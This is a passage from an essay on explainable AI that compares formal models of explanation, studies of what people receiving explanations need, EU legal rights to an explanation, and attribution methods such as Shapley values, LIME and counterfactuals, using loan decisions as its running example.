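| The cards | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 72% |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 27% |
| The income | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 1% |

The last column comes from raising e to the power of 5V, which gives about 33.1, 12.2 and 0.5, and dividing each result by the sum of all three.

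If the applicant knew about her cards but not her income, the same calculation would give her income 72% and her cards 1%, even though the bank's rule and decision would not change. This fits Miller's advice, drawn from Hilton's work, that an explainer should leave out causes the explainee probably knows already.

The example also shows why a partner model is useful. If the clerk thinks she is equally likely to know only about the income or only about the cards, V drops to about 0.28 for either fact alone and stays at 0.50 for both, so he mentions both about 61% of the time. An explainer who doesn't know what the other person knows will tend to say more, and some of it will be redundant.

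Chandra and colleagues compared their model with the choices of 100 people, five of whom they later excluded for misunderstanding the task. Participants saw a map of a small town with two shops, a bank and a cash machine. In each of 15 scenarios, Alice was taking Bob to buy a snack, and up to four things could interfere, such as Main Street being closed or Alice needing cash. At some point Bob asked why they were going that way, and participants ticked the facts they thought Alice should mention.

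The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in people's choices. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 88% |
| Alice assumes that Bob expects nothing unusual | 86% |
| Alice ignores what might surprise Bob later | 81% |
| No social cost for telling Bob what he knows | 51% |

The social cost mattered most, because without it the model predicted that people would fairly often add facts that they actually hardly ever mentioned. The ability to look ahead also helped. In one scenario, participants told Bob that Main Street was closed even though this had nothing to do with his question, apparently because he would otherwise have wondered about it on the way back.

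Working out Bob's beliefs from his behaviour, the model's version of monitoring, added only two percentage points, but it did explain some choices. In one scenario, Bob walked east without comment and asked "why?" only when they turned south. His silence suggested that he already knew the western shop was closed, so participants preferred to tell him that Alice didn't need cash. Mostly, though, Alice did almost as well by assuming that Bob knew of nothing unusual. This may reflect the 15 scenarios more than explanation in general, because people in real conversations have all sorts of odd beliefs, as the tutors' pupils did.

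The study can't show whether the favoured explanations work, because Bob was imaginary and nobody checked whether a listener understood them. The model also leaves out much of the loop. Alice speaks only once, and Bob's question stays fixed, so what needs explaining can't shift as it did at the bank.

Chandra and colleagues name several other gaps. Bob is never uncertain about which belief is right, and he can reason without limit. But a chess player who asks why an expert gave up her queen may know all the rules and have failed to see five moves ahead, so there is no false belief to correct. People also ask "why?" about things that don't surprise them, such as the colour of the sky.

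Bob also takes Alice's remarks at face value. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a listener who considers why the speaker chose those words. Without such a listener, a model can't represent an applicant who reads that she rents her flat and concludes that renting counted against her.

Another omission is the listener's goal. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied people's goals and the actions open to them across 12 conditions. Participants preferred explanations that showed the listener which action would work best. For example, an applicant who can cancel three cards tomorrow but can't raise her income may benefit from hearing about the cards even if she already knew about them, because she may not have realised that cancelling them would be enough.

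Despite these gaps, Chandra and colleagues have used the framework to build a tool for programmers. In JavaScript, adding two empty lists gives an empty piece of text, where most people would expect an error. When a user asks why, the tool searches for a faulty version of JavaScript in which the user's expectation would be correct. It treats the faults in that version as the user's misconceptions and explains only those points. Human tutors find this kind of diagnosis difficult, but it helps that programming languages have exact rules and that researchers have catalogued common mistakes about them.

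### Explaining without causing regret

Collins and colleagues extended the social term to cover emotion. Participants played a doctor whose patient has a fatal disease and wants to know why. The disease can come from a virus, from heavy drinking in youth, or from both. The patient knows how much he drank, but only the doctor can calculate whether it was too much for him. The doctor also knows whether the patient is at ease with his past choices or tends to torment himself about them. The patient has only days to live and gave up alcohol long ago, so nothing the doctor says can affect his health.

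The researchers excluded 25 people who failed a quiz about the disease, leaving 100 participants. In each of six cases, participants decided whether to mention the virus result, the drinking result, both or neither. At the end, 49% said they had taken the patient's temperament into account. The researchers called this group "tactful" and the others "candid".

Tactful participants reported both results 57% of the time, while candid participants did so 84% of the time. When an insecure patient had drunk too much and also had the virus, tactful participants tended to mention only the virus. They were more open with patients who were at ease with the past or who had not drunk too much.

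The model's social term was the regret an explanation might cause, which depends on how likely the patient thinks his illness would have been if he hadn't drunk. The model accounted for 84% of the variation in tactful participants' choices with this term and 58% without it. The term made no difference for candid participants. Some of this contrast was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted people by whether they said they considered temperament. Still, the contrast suggests that people's accounts of their own reasoning were roughly right. The participants were ordinary Americans, not doctors, and many had trouble with the causal side of the task.

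Tactful explanations could mislead patients. A patient who had both causes but heard only about the virus might conclude that his drinking had nothing to do with his condition. The model includes a penalty for leaving someone with a false belief of this kind, and the penalty weight that best fitted tactful participants was less than half the weight for candid ones.

Sparing a dying man's feelings may justify this drawback. But we usually tell people about their own part in an outcome because they might do something about it, and the experiment deliberately removed that reason. The loan applicant is most likely to regret her six credit cards, but they are also the cause she can change. A system that only minimised regret would blame her income instead. The formula can include any social term, even one that represents the bank's wish to avoid complaints.

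### Reconciling two models of a plan

In automated planning, a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The program can prove that its plan is the best one according to its own model of the world, but that proof is no use to a person whose model is different. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this kind of explanation a "soliloquy".

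Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. An observer who doesn't know the robot well sees no need to tuck in the arm, so the plan looks one step too long to her, although the robot might topple over without that step.

Chakraborti and colleagues represent each party's model as a list of facts about the starting point, the goal and the possible actions, including what each action requires, achieves and costs. An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's list. It is complete if, according to the corrected list, no other plan that works costs less than the robot's. The ideal is a minimally complete explanation, which uses as few corrections as possible. In the Fetch example, the only correction needed is that moving requires a tucked arm.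 *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly defines explanation as an update after which the robot's best plan is also the best in the human's model.

To find the smallest set of corrections, a program starts with the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan is the best one under the corrected model. Every correction must match the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule the program could also generate false explanations that make the plan look good.

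A short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Fetch also has to crouch before it moves, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch automatically. An observer who has heard only about the arm and later learns that Fetch must crouch will expect it to tuck and then crouch, so its plan will look one step too short. A longer explanation, with one extra correction, avoids this by including both that moving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues call this version monotonic, because no further true fact about the robot can undo it.

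They tested the method on three standard planning problems and created the "human" models by deleting facts at random. In a block-stacking problem, the two models differed in ten facts. Two or three corrections were enough to justify a plan, and the sturdier version took three to five. But in a delivery problem with five differences, the program needed four or five corrections, so it saved little. The search could also be slow. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

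The method defines the goal as a model in which the plan makes sense, the estimate as the human's present model, and the gap as the number of corrections between them. These precise definitions depend on strong assumptions, which Chakraborti and colleagues state openly. They assume that the robot already has the human's model, in the same format as its own, and that the human can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. In the notation of Rohlfing and colleagues, the method assumes that M_ER(C_EE[t]) equals C_EE[t], which the tutoring studies suggest is the hardest thing to achieve.

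Counting corrections also ignores how people feel about them, so it can't help choose among equally small sets. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites a study in which users valued some of these sets more than others. A planner could give each correction its own cost, as Chakraborti and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to work out those costs.

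### When the other person's model is unknown

In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) substitute a copy of the agent's own model for the missing human model. They assume that the observer's model of the agent has the same structure as the agent's own, with the same possible goals and plans, but assigns them different probabilities. A measure called H is lower when the observer is more likely to infer the agent's real intention, and the agent chooses the remark that would reduce H most.

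In a user study, a robot announced the steps of its plan one by one while people tried to guess its goal. They identified the goal sooner when the robot announced the most informative steps first than when it went through the plan forwards or backwards. On average, the most informative steps were those that directly achieved part of the goal.

The same measure can also change what an agent does. Persiani and Hellström trained a program to cross tunnels while walking on cells of one colour, then rewarded it for making its colour obvious. It began to avoid the other colours. An agent that makes its intention plain may have less to explain, but this one also became a little worse at its task. At the strongest setting, it completed 87% of the tunnels without hitting an obstacle, compared with 99% before. For the explanations themselves, which highlight the cells that matter to the program, they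 give only a few example pictures.

An agent that models people as copies of itself is likely to make the same mistake as Chi, Siler and Jeong's tutors, who judged their students by the correct account and missed what the students believed instead. Persiani and Hellström answer that a larger model could contain both the agent's ideas and the observer's, giving a probability of zero to the ideas each party lacks. This works in principle, but someone must first find out what the observer's ideas are.

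An explainer can also let the person reveal where their understanding differs from its own. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model matches this phrase with "green_mug" in the robot's database, then finds that the robot's record of the room contains no such object. The system concludes that the user can see a cup the robot has missed and tells them so, without needing a full model of what the user believes.

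The user can also contradict the robot. If the robot claims that a drawer is already open and the user says it is closed, the system can change the robot's record. For the missing cup, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair to give the camera a better view. The user and the robot can therefore correct each other, which is closer to co-construction than what the other formal models allow.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to find an object, but only 79% of the failures in which a condition for an action was not met. Many of these errors came from odd labels. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook the cabinet for a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the figure to 92%.

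No one has yet studied the system with users. It also does little to check whether an explanation has worked. The user can object or carry on, and a user who carries on may not have understood the explanation.

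## What the person receiving an explanation needs

An explainer can check carefully that someone understands and still explain the wrong thing. A clerk might make sure that a refused applicant knows how the bank calculates her score, when she only wanted to know how soon she could apply again. To judge whether an explanation has worked, we first have to establish what the person needed to know or do.

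### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish two types of understanding that an explanation can produce. Comprehension, or "knowing that", means a person grasps the facts and how they are connected, and can put them into words. Enabledness, or "knowing how", means the person can do or decide something.

Comprehension and enabledness each range from shallow to deep. A loan applicant with shallow comprehension knows that her credit history is too short, while one with deep comprehension also knows why lenders care about this and how it interacts with her income. Shallow enabledness lets her follow an instruction to apply again in ten months, and deep enabledness lets her work out which loans she could get.

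Buschmeier and colleagues give examples of all four combinations, mostly from programming and grammar:

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow comprehension** | A novice programmer can make a loop run three times, but doesn't know that a changing condition could also stop it | A native speaker of English chooses correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating", but can't say why |
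| **Deep comprehension** | Someone knows a lot about spinning wheels, fibres and twist, but not how fast to draw out the wool | A scholar of English uses both forms without effort and can explain the choice to a learner |

They call the last combination a prerequisite for agency, which here means using what one knows flexibly to reach one's own goals.

They also argue that the two types usually grow together. A novice who changes a line of a program and watches the result learns what the line means, which lets her try bolder changes. But the two can grow unevenly. Someone can run a ready-made script by pasting commands into the right place, and even adapt it slightly, without learning what the commands mean. This works only up to a point, because a person needs some grasp of a problem to know what to ask a colleague or a chatbot. Practice can even make comprehension less accessible, since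 people who do something automatically are often no longer aware of the rules they once learnt.

The argument is plausible, but it is conceptual and partly hard to test. Buschmeier and colleagues say that comprehension becomes visible only through abilities, such as summarising a text, which are also signs of enabledness, so any test is likely to find the two together. The native speaker is also a difficult case for their claim, because few skills go deeper than speaking one's own language. However, she did not learn English through explanations, so the claim may still hold for skills that people do learn that way.

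Buschmeier and colleagues apply the model to a client who asks for a loan on a bank's website. The system rejects her application, and she asks how the result would differ with another income, amount or term. She learns that small changes to several figures may work better than a large change to one, and she gradually becomes able to predict the decision. But they assume that she already knows how to ask such questions and interpret the answers. Most applicants probably don't, and a system that only answers questions leaves all the work of understanding to them.

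Buschmeier and colleagues also expect people to misjudge their comprehension more than their enabledness. This may be because a failed attempt is hard to overlook. They cite a study of dental training in which supervisors watched how students moved to look into a patient's mouth. The movements could show that a student who claimed to understand a procedure did not.

### How it works and what it is for

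Philosophers of technology say that things people make have a dual nature. In *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024) call the two sides "Architecture" and "Relevance". Architecture covers what people can observe or measure, such as parts, structure and mechanism. Relevance covers purposes and what the thing means to its users. This resembles Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?", but it concerns a whole artefact rather than a single event.

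People often need to know a little about a system's purpose to make sense of its architecture, and vice versa. A learner driver needs to know what the clutch does for her, but not how engineers designed it. In the loan example, the architecture includes the rule that converts months of credit into points, and the purpose is to predict who will repay. An applicant needs to know the purpose to judge whether the rule is sensible, and the rule to work out how it affected her score.

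Schaffer and colleagues studied which side explainers think people need. They asked nine students, aged 21 to 32, to learn the board game Quarto and explain it to someone else. In Quarto, players try to complete a row of four pieces that share a feature, such as colour or height, and each player chooses the piece their opponent places next. The students had to explain the game without having it in front of them, and to prepare the listener to win.

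The researchers interviewed each explainer before they met the listener and again afterwards. They also showed them scenes from a video of the explanation, 50 in all, and asked what the listener had needed at that moment. They then counted how often the explainers mentioned an interest they thought the listener had:

| When explainers described the listener's interests | Architecture | Purpose and meaning |
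|---|---|---|
| Before they met | 58 | 107 |
| Watching scenes from the start | 25 | 2 |
| Watching scenes from the middle | 66 | 23 |
| Watching scenes from the end | 27 | 2 |
| Looking back afterwards | 83 | 65 |

Before the explanation, the students expected people to care about things like winning, learning and socialising. Once they began explaining, they concentrated on pieces and rules. Interest in purpose came up again midway through the explanation, but 18 of those 23 mentions referred to something the listener had said, such as a question about why anyone would hand over a piece that lets the opponent win. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that explainers struggled to anticipate such interests and learnt about them mainly from the listeners.

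The interview questions may partly explain the sharp fall at the start. The early questions were about what the listener might enjoy or find important in board games, while those about the video were about "knowledge needs", which invites answers about rules. The researchers had changed the wording because people gave short answers to the original question in pilot studies.

Explainers often stopped even though they thought the listener still had gaps in understanding. In a shorter paper on the same study, *Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, Schaffer and colleagues report that explainers usually thought the missing details of architecture didn't matter for playing. Other gaps, such as how to apply a strategy, were more serious, but explainers felt that people could learn this only by playing. That is a sensible reason to stop, but many explainers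 noticed the gaps only when they watched the video, and several said they had been too busy explaining to attend to the other person.

The study used only nine students and one simple game, so we can't tell from it how common any of this is. The researchers also didn't ask the listeners what they had wanted, so the study only covers what explainers believed listeners wanted. The biology tutors showed how wrong such beliefs can be.

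### The questions people ask

Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by collecting people's questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020), an interview study at IBM, did this with a "question bank" of nine types. The examples here adapt them to the loan:

| Type | What someone might ask the bank |
|---|---|
| How | How does the system reach its decisions in general? |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? |
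| Why not | Why didn't it offer me a smaller loan instead? |
| What if | What would it decide if I earned 200 euros more a month? |
| How to be that | What is the least I would have to change to get the loan? |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before I lost the offer? |
| Input | What data did the bank use to train the system? |
| Output | What does my score mean? |
| Performance | How often is the system wrong? |

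"How?" mostly asks for comprehension, while "How to be that?" asks for enabledness. "Why?" can ask for either.

The researchers interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners who worked on IBM's AI products. The interviewees first listed questions their users asked, then discussed cards showing the question types. Of the 170 questions that came up, 124 fitted the question bank. Another 22, such as "what is the summary of the article?", didn't generalise to AI products, and the bank had missed the remaining 24. It therefore covered 84% of the relevant questions.

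This is a good result, but the researchers derived the types largely from what existing XAI methods could answer, and they learned about users only from designers at one company. Most of the products these designers worked on helped professionals with analysis and decisions. A refused applicant might ask "Who can I complain to?", which fits none of the nine types.

The interviews also show why users ask these questions, which is at least as useful as knowing what they ask. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, and its users wanted to know why a delivery would be late because the cause determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a quick phone call. Users of another system wanted to know how it extracted information from clinical notes so that they could write their notes differently. A third designer said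 that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with everything around that decision.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the question bank into a design process. Designers collect users' questions, choose techniques that can answer them, and later evaluate the result against the same questions. The researchers tried this process on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

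Few researchers seem to begin by studying what people need. Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, reviewed 53 papers published up to May 2022 in one large computing library. People took part in evaluating the system in 85% of the papers, but researchers studied people's needs or circumstances as part of the design work in only 28%. Only 17% did both. The review included only papers with at least one user study, so the figures for explainable AI research as a whole are probably lower.

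### A developer, a loan officer and an applicant

People who ask about the same system may need very different answers. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort them by what they know and what they want to achieve. For the bank's system, three of their groups look like this:

| | Knowledge of lending | Knowledge of AI | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the system |
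| Loan officer | High | Low | Use its output to support decisions |
| Applicant | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust a decision |

Their fourth group, auditors and compliance officers, has medium knowledge of both and checks whether the system is fair and legal.

Suppose the system has started to refuse nearly everyone who has recently moved house. The developer needs to know which part of the model or data is responsible, and will accept a long technical explanation. The loan officer has a customer waiting and needs to know whether to overrule the system this time. The applicant needs to know that her new address counted against her and whether she can do anything about it.

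Dhar and colleagues suggest that explanations of single cases suit loan officers and applicants, while developers and auditors need to understand the system's general behaviour. This is a reasonable starting point, but an applicant who suspects discrimination also needs to know about the general behaviour, because she can't tell from her own case whether the bank refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

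Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also overlap, and an applicant may know more about lending than the officer. They also mention trust, but that may be the bank's goal more than the applicant's. *Questioning the AI* notes that product teams often worry about users trusting a system too little, and it distinguishes greater trust from appropriate trust.

### When the need changes partway through

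A designer can start from a person's role, but people's needs can change as they learn. The researchers at Paderborn and Bielefeld imagine a job seeker using an AI system that compares her with similar clients and recommends a very unusual combination of further training. At first she may doubt the suggestion and want a justification she can examine and perhaps reject.

Suppose the system tells her that the combination would qualify her for work in health services, and describes that work. As she learns more about the field, the idea may begin to appeal to her. If it does, she needs guidance on how to follow the suggestion, such as which course to take first and how to pay for it, instead of an explanation of why the system made it or grounds for doubting it.

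A fixed profile of her as a sceptic would now be out of date. She might also learn about the night shifts and start doubting again, so her needs don't have to change in a set order.

The example is imaginary, but the Quarto study offers modest support for it. Listeners asked most of their questions about strategy and meaning in the middle of the explanation, after the explainer had introduced the pieces and some of the rules. These questions probably depended on what the listeners had just learnt, as the applicant's question about a second credit card did.

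### Understanding a decision well enough to contest it

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that the decision-maker may prefer not to give. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. For years it was unclear how much this required.

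In an Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK hadn't received enough information, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that she had. CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the company had to give her. The expert's answer included her data, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. It also included a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

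The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation". The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for a decision to effectively use their GDPR rights to give their views on it and contest it. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement.

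The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to Miller's advice to compare the outcome with an alternative and leave out most of the causes. But the court also requires the explanation to describe what the company really did, so it can't substitute a more persuasive story.

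An explanation short enough to understand may still contain too little detail to check. CK could hardly have told whether a clear sentence was true just by reading it. The expert's list would have helped with checking, but few people could use it. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This arrangement is meant to balance secrecy against access, but it also gives someone better equipped than CK a chance to notice a false explanation.

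Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, this right also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help. The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include recruitment and credit scoring, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *AI Act changes*.

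It is less clear whether people can already use this right. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains that the new date, 2 December 2027, applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. An organisation could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

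### When a short explanation is enough

People usually need much less than CK did. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that a long explanation can annoy someone who wants a single fact or action. A person who wants to search the internet needs to know where to type, not how the search engine ranks pages. How much effort people make to understand something also depends on whether they expect to succeed and what they would gain.

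The IBM designers said explanations were critical when a system's output was unexpected, unfamiliar or disagreeable. This fits the finding that surprise prompts people to ask "why?" But surprise alone is not a reliable guide to when someone needs an explanation, because some users wanted one even when they agreed with the system. The explanation made them more confident or helped them decide what to do next.

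Schaffer and colleagues propose that a system could stop explaining when the person shows no further interest and knows enough for what she wants to do. It would have to check both, because someone who stops asking questions may have given up. People also can't ask about an error they have no reason to suspect. So it matters that the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions made solely by automated means, and about the logic involved, even if nobody asks.

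## Methods that only generate explanations

A bank that has to tell applicants about the logic of its decisions can use ready-made software. Such software typically takes a trained model and one applicant's data and produces an explanation, such as a ranking of factors, which the applicant has no part in making.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, invented a bank that is useful for comparing these methods, because we know how it really decides. The Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit only if he is a man, and it rejects every woman. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets a rejection. For their calculations, Urbaniak and colleagues loosened the policy so that the bank checks about one woman in five. The chances of getting a loan are then:

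| | Bad credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0% | 18% |
| Man | 4.5% | 90% |

Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex have bad credit, so the average chance is 28.13%.

### Dividing a prediction between features

Shapley values, the scores that Chromik and colleagues showed their participants, were designed to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game according to what each contributed. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. *shapr* (2025), a paper about software for computing them, describes the value as a feature's contribution to the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other features being known or unknown. For feature j it is:

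φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs through every set of features that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the prediction for a person when we know only the features in S, so the second bracket is how much the prediction changes when we also learn j. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

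With two features there are only two orders, and each has a weight of one half. Before we know anything about Alice, her predicted chance is the average, 28.13%. If we learn only that she is a woman, it falls to 9%, and if we learn only that her credit is bad, it falls to 2.25%. Once we know both, it is zero. In percentage points, the drops are:

| Order | Drop from being a woman | Drop from bad credit |
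|---|---|---|
| Gender first | 19.13 | 9.00 |
| Credit first | 2.25 | 25.88 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 10.69 | 17.44 |

The bank probably never looked at Alice's credit, yet these scores make it seem like her main problem. Urbaniak and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method. Their own method can hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and it ranks her gender first.

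The two scores, however, correctly show how Alice's prediction comes to differ from the average applicant's, and bad credit does lower a prediction more than being a woman does. But Alice wanted to know what happened in her own case, and she couldn't tell from a chart of the scores that it answers a different question.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method based on Shapley values. Part of its appeal is a proof that no other way of dividing up a prediction meets three reasonable conditions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out:

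- The scores and the average prediction add up to the actual prediction.
- A feature that doesn't differ from its reference value gets a score of zero.
- If a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever the other features, its score in the first model is no lower.

But the proof takes v as given, and someone has to choose it. If we don't know Alice's credit, we could substitute the credit of all applicants or only that of women. In this example both choices give the same scores, because women have bad credit as often as men. If women had bad credit more often, Alice's scores would depend on the choice, even with the same model.

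### Surrogates and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single case. The best-known method, LIME, appeared in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME generates variations on the case, records what the complicated model predicts for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The features with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation.

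The result depends on what counts as the neighbourhood. If we fit the formula to all four kinds of applicant and treat them equally, it adds 38 points for being a man and 52 for good credit, and gives Alice a chance of −17%. If we include only Alice and the applicants who differ from her in one respect, the weights shrink to 4.5 and 18. A straight-line formula can't express that good credit raises a man's chance much more than a woman's. The random choice of variations adds further uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out.

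A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A program searches for a small change to the person's data that reverses the result. If any chance above 50% counts as a yes, the only possible answer for Alice is that she would have got the loan if she had been a man with good credit.

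She can't act on this, but she could show it to a lawyer. Designers often restrict the search to things people can change. Sokol, in *Human-Centred Explainability*, contrasts "Had you been 10 years younger" with advice to pay off a credit card. With that restriction, the search would find nothing for Alice, because good credit alone leaves her at 18%. A method that is good at finding advice may therefore fail to expose discrimination.

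### What these methods take for granted

A bank that relies only on a method for generating explanations assumes that it knows what needs explaining. For example, the software explains Alice's score, but she may be more puzzled about why the form asked for her gender.

The bank also assumes that accurate information is enough for understanding. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show how this assumption can fail, using an imaginary 32-year-old applicant. Her bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be fine and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. Neither assumption follows from the counterfactual, and with some models both are false. She can't tell from the explanation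 which kind of model her bank uses.

Finally, the bank assumes that recipients are much alike. It would give a loan officer and a regulator the same two scores it gives Alice, though only Alice has to decide what to do about a rejection.

Rohlfing and colleagues made similar criticisms of XAI research when they proposed their own framework. They named three limitations:

- **A passive explainee.** Researchers tend to call an explanation complete when it accurately describes the inside of a system, so the person who receives it has nothing to contribute.
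- **A narrow view of the social process.** Researchers who do consider the recipient often stop at personalising the explanation to her traits or intentions.
- **Undifferentiated understanding.** Researchers rarely separate the kinds of understanding that people need. Alice might understand why the bank rejected her without knowing how to complain, and a single rating of "understanding" would hide this.

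These criticisms are much less damaging when the explanation is for a developer. Unlike Alice, a developer usually knows what she wants to find out, can interpret the scores, and can run the software again with a different question.

### Four things people call an explanation

The word "interactive" covers a lot in this field, and a system can be personalised or interactive without any co-construction. Here is what Alice might get from four different systems:

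| | What Alice gets | What can change as she uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Static output | A chart showing 17.4 for credit and 10.7 for gender | Nothing |
| Personalised output | The same scores in a plain sentence, because her profile lists her as new to lending | Nothing, once the profile has determined the wording |
| Interactive display | Switches for gender and credit that show her new chance of a loan | The figures she sees |
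| Co-constructed explanation | A conversation that takes account of what she says | The explanation and the question it answers |

The interactive display would be far more useful to Alice than the chart. If she changes her credit to "good", her chance rises to 18%, and if she then changes her gender, it rises to 90%. But she has to think of trying both. If she tries only her credit, she may leave believing she is on the right track, and the system cannot detect this. Sokol makes the same point under the heading "Interactive ≠ Social", using the example of a static explanation behind a dynamic interface.

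Now suppose Alice talks to a clerk who has seen the scores. She says she will spend a year repairing her credit and then apply again. The clerk realises she has misread the chart and tells her this would raise her chance only to 18%. She asks why it would help so little, and mentions that her credit file shows no enquiry from the bank. The clerk didn't know this. It means her credit can't have played any part in her rejection, and she now wants to know why the bank didn't check it.

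The attribution method could not have led to this conclusion, because the credit check was not one of its two features. To include it, a designer would have had to realise beforehand that it mattered.

An interactive display is sometimes hard to distinguish from co-construction. In one of Sokol's examples, a system tells an applicant that he would have got the loan if he earned £5,000 more. He asks whether he could do something about his debts instead, and the system replies that cancelling one of his three credit cards would be enough. His question determines which explanation he gets next, which a switch on a screen couldn't do. But the system has no estimate of what he understands, and the subject is still how to reverse the decision. Sokol describes the exchange as a way to personalise explanations, which seems right.

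### The case for generating explanations

A strong defence of attribution and counterfactual methods is that others can check their results. To test Alice's counterfactual, an auditor only has to enter the details of a man with good credit and see whether the model approves him. Her Shapley values must add up to 28.13, and a second auditor with the same model, data and choice of v will get the same values. LIME is less reproducible because it samples at random, though fixing the sample solves that. By contrast, if a clerk explains the rejection in his own words, the auditor may not know what he said.

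These tests need no human participants. Researchers call this functionally grounded evaluation, a term that *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) traces to Doshi-Velez and Kim. A bank can run such a test on every application it has ever received and repeat it whenever the model changes, which it couldn't do with interviews.

Tests with people can also give the wrong answer. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that teaches chess concepts to show that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality or correctness. A study that compares a new method with giving users no explanation, and measures only whether they liked it, will therefore nearly always produce a favourable result.

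A finished explanation can answer some follow-up questions in advance. Günther and colleagues propose "explanation cards", on which the provider states what a reader may conclude. They trained a simple model on German credit data and wrote a card for an applicant with no savings. The card advises her to save 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that saving more would work, that the advice fails if she opens a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job could change the result. The provider can work this out because it has the model, while the applicant could only guess.

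For attributions, a card shows how much the prediction actually changes when one feature changes. Günther and colleagues give a medical example in which the scores for age rise with age among similar patients, although the predicted risk for the patient being assessed would fall if that patient were older. The card would show that the scores are misleading in this case. Günther and colleagues also prove that explanations with suitable guarantees of stability are informative about the model, but this is a mathematical property and doesn't establish that applicants will read the card correctly. The provider still has to guess which misreadings to prevent.

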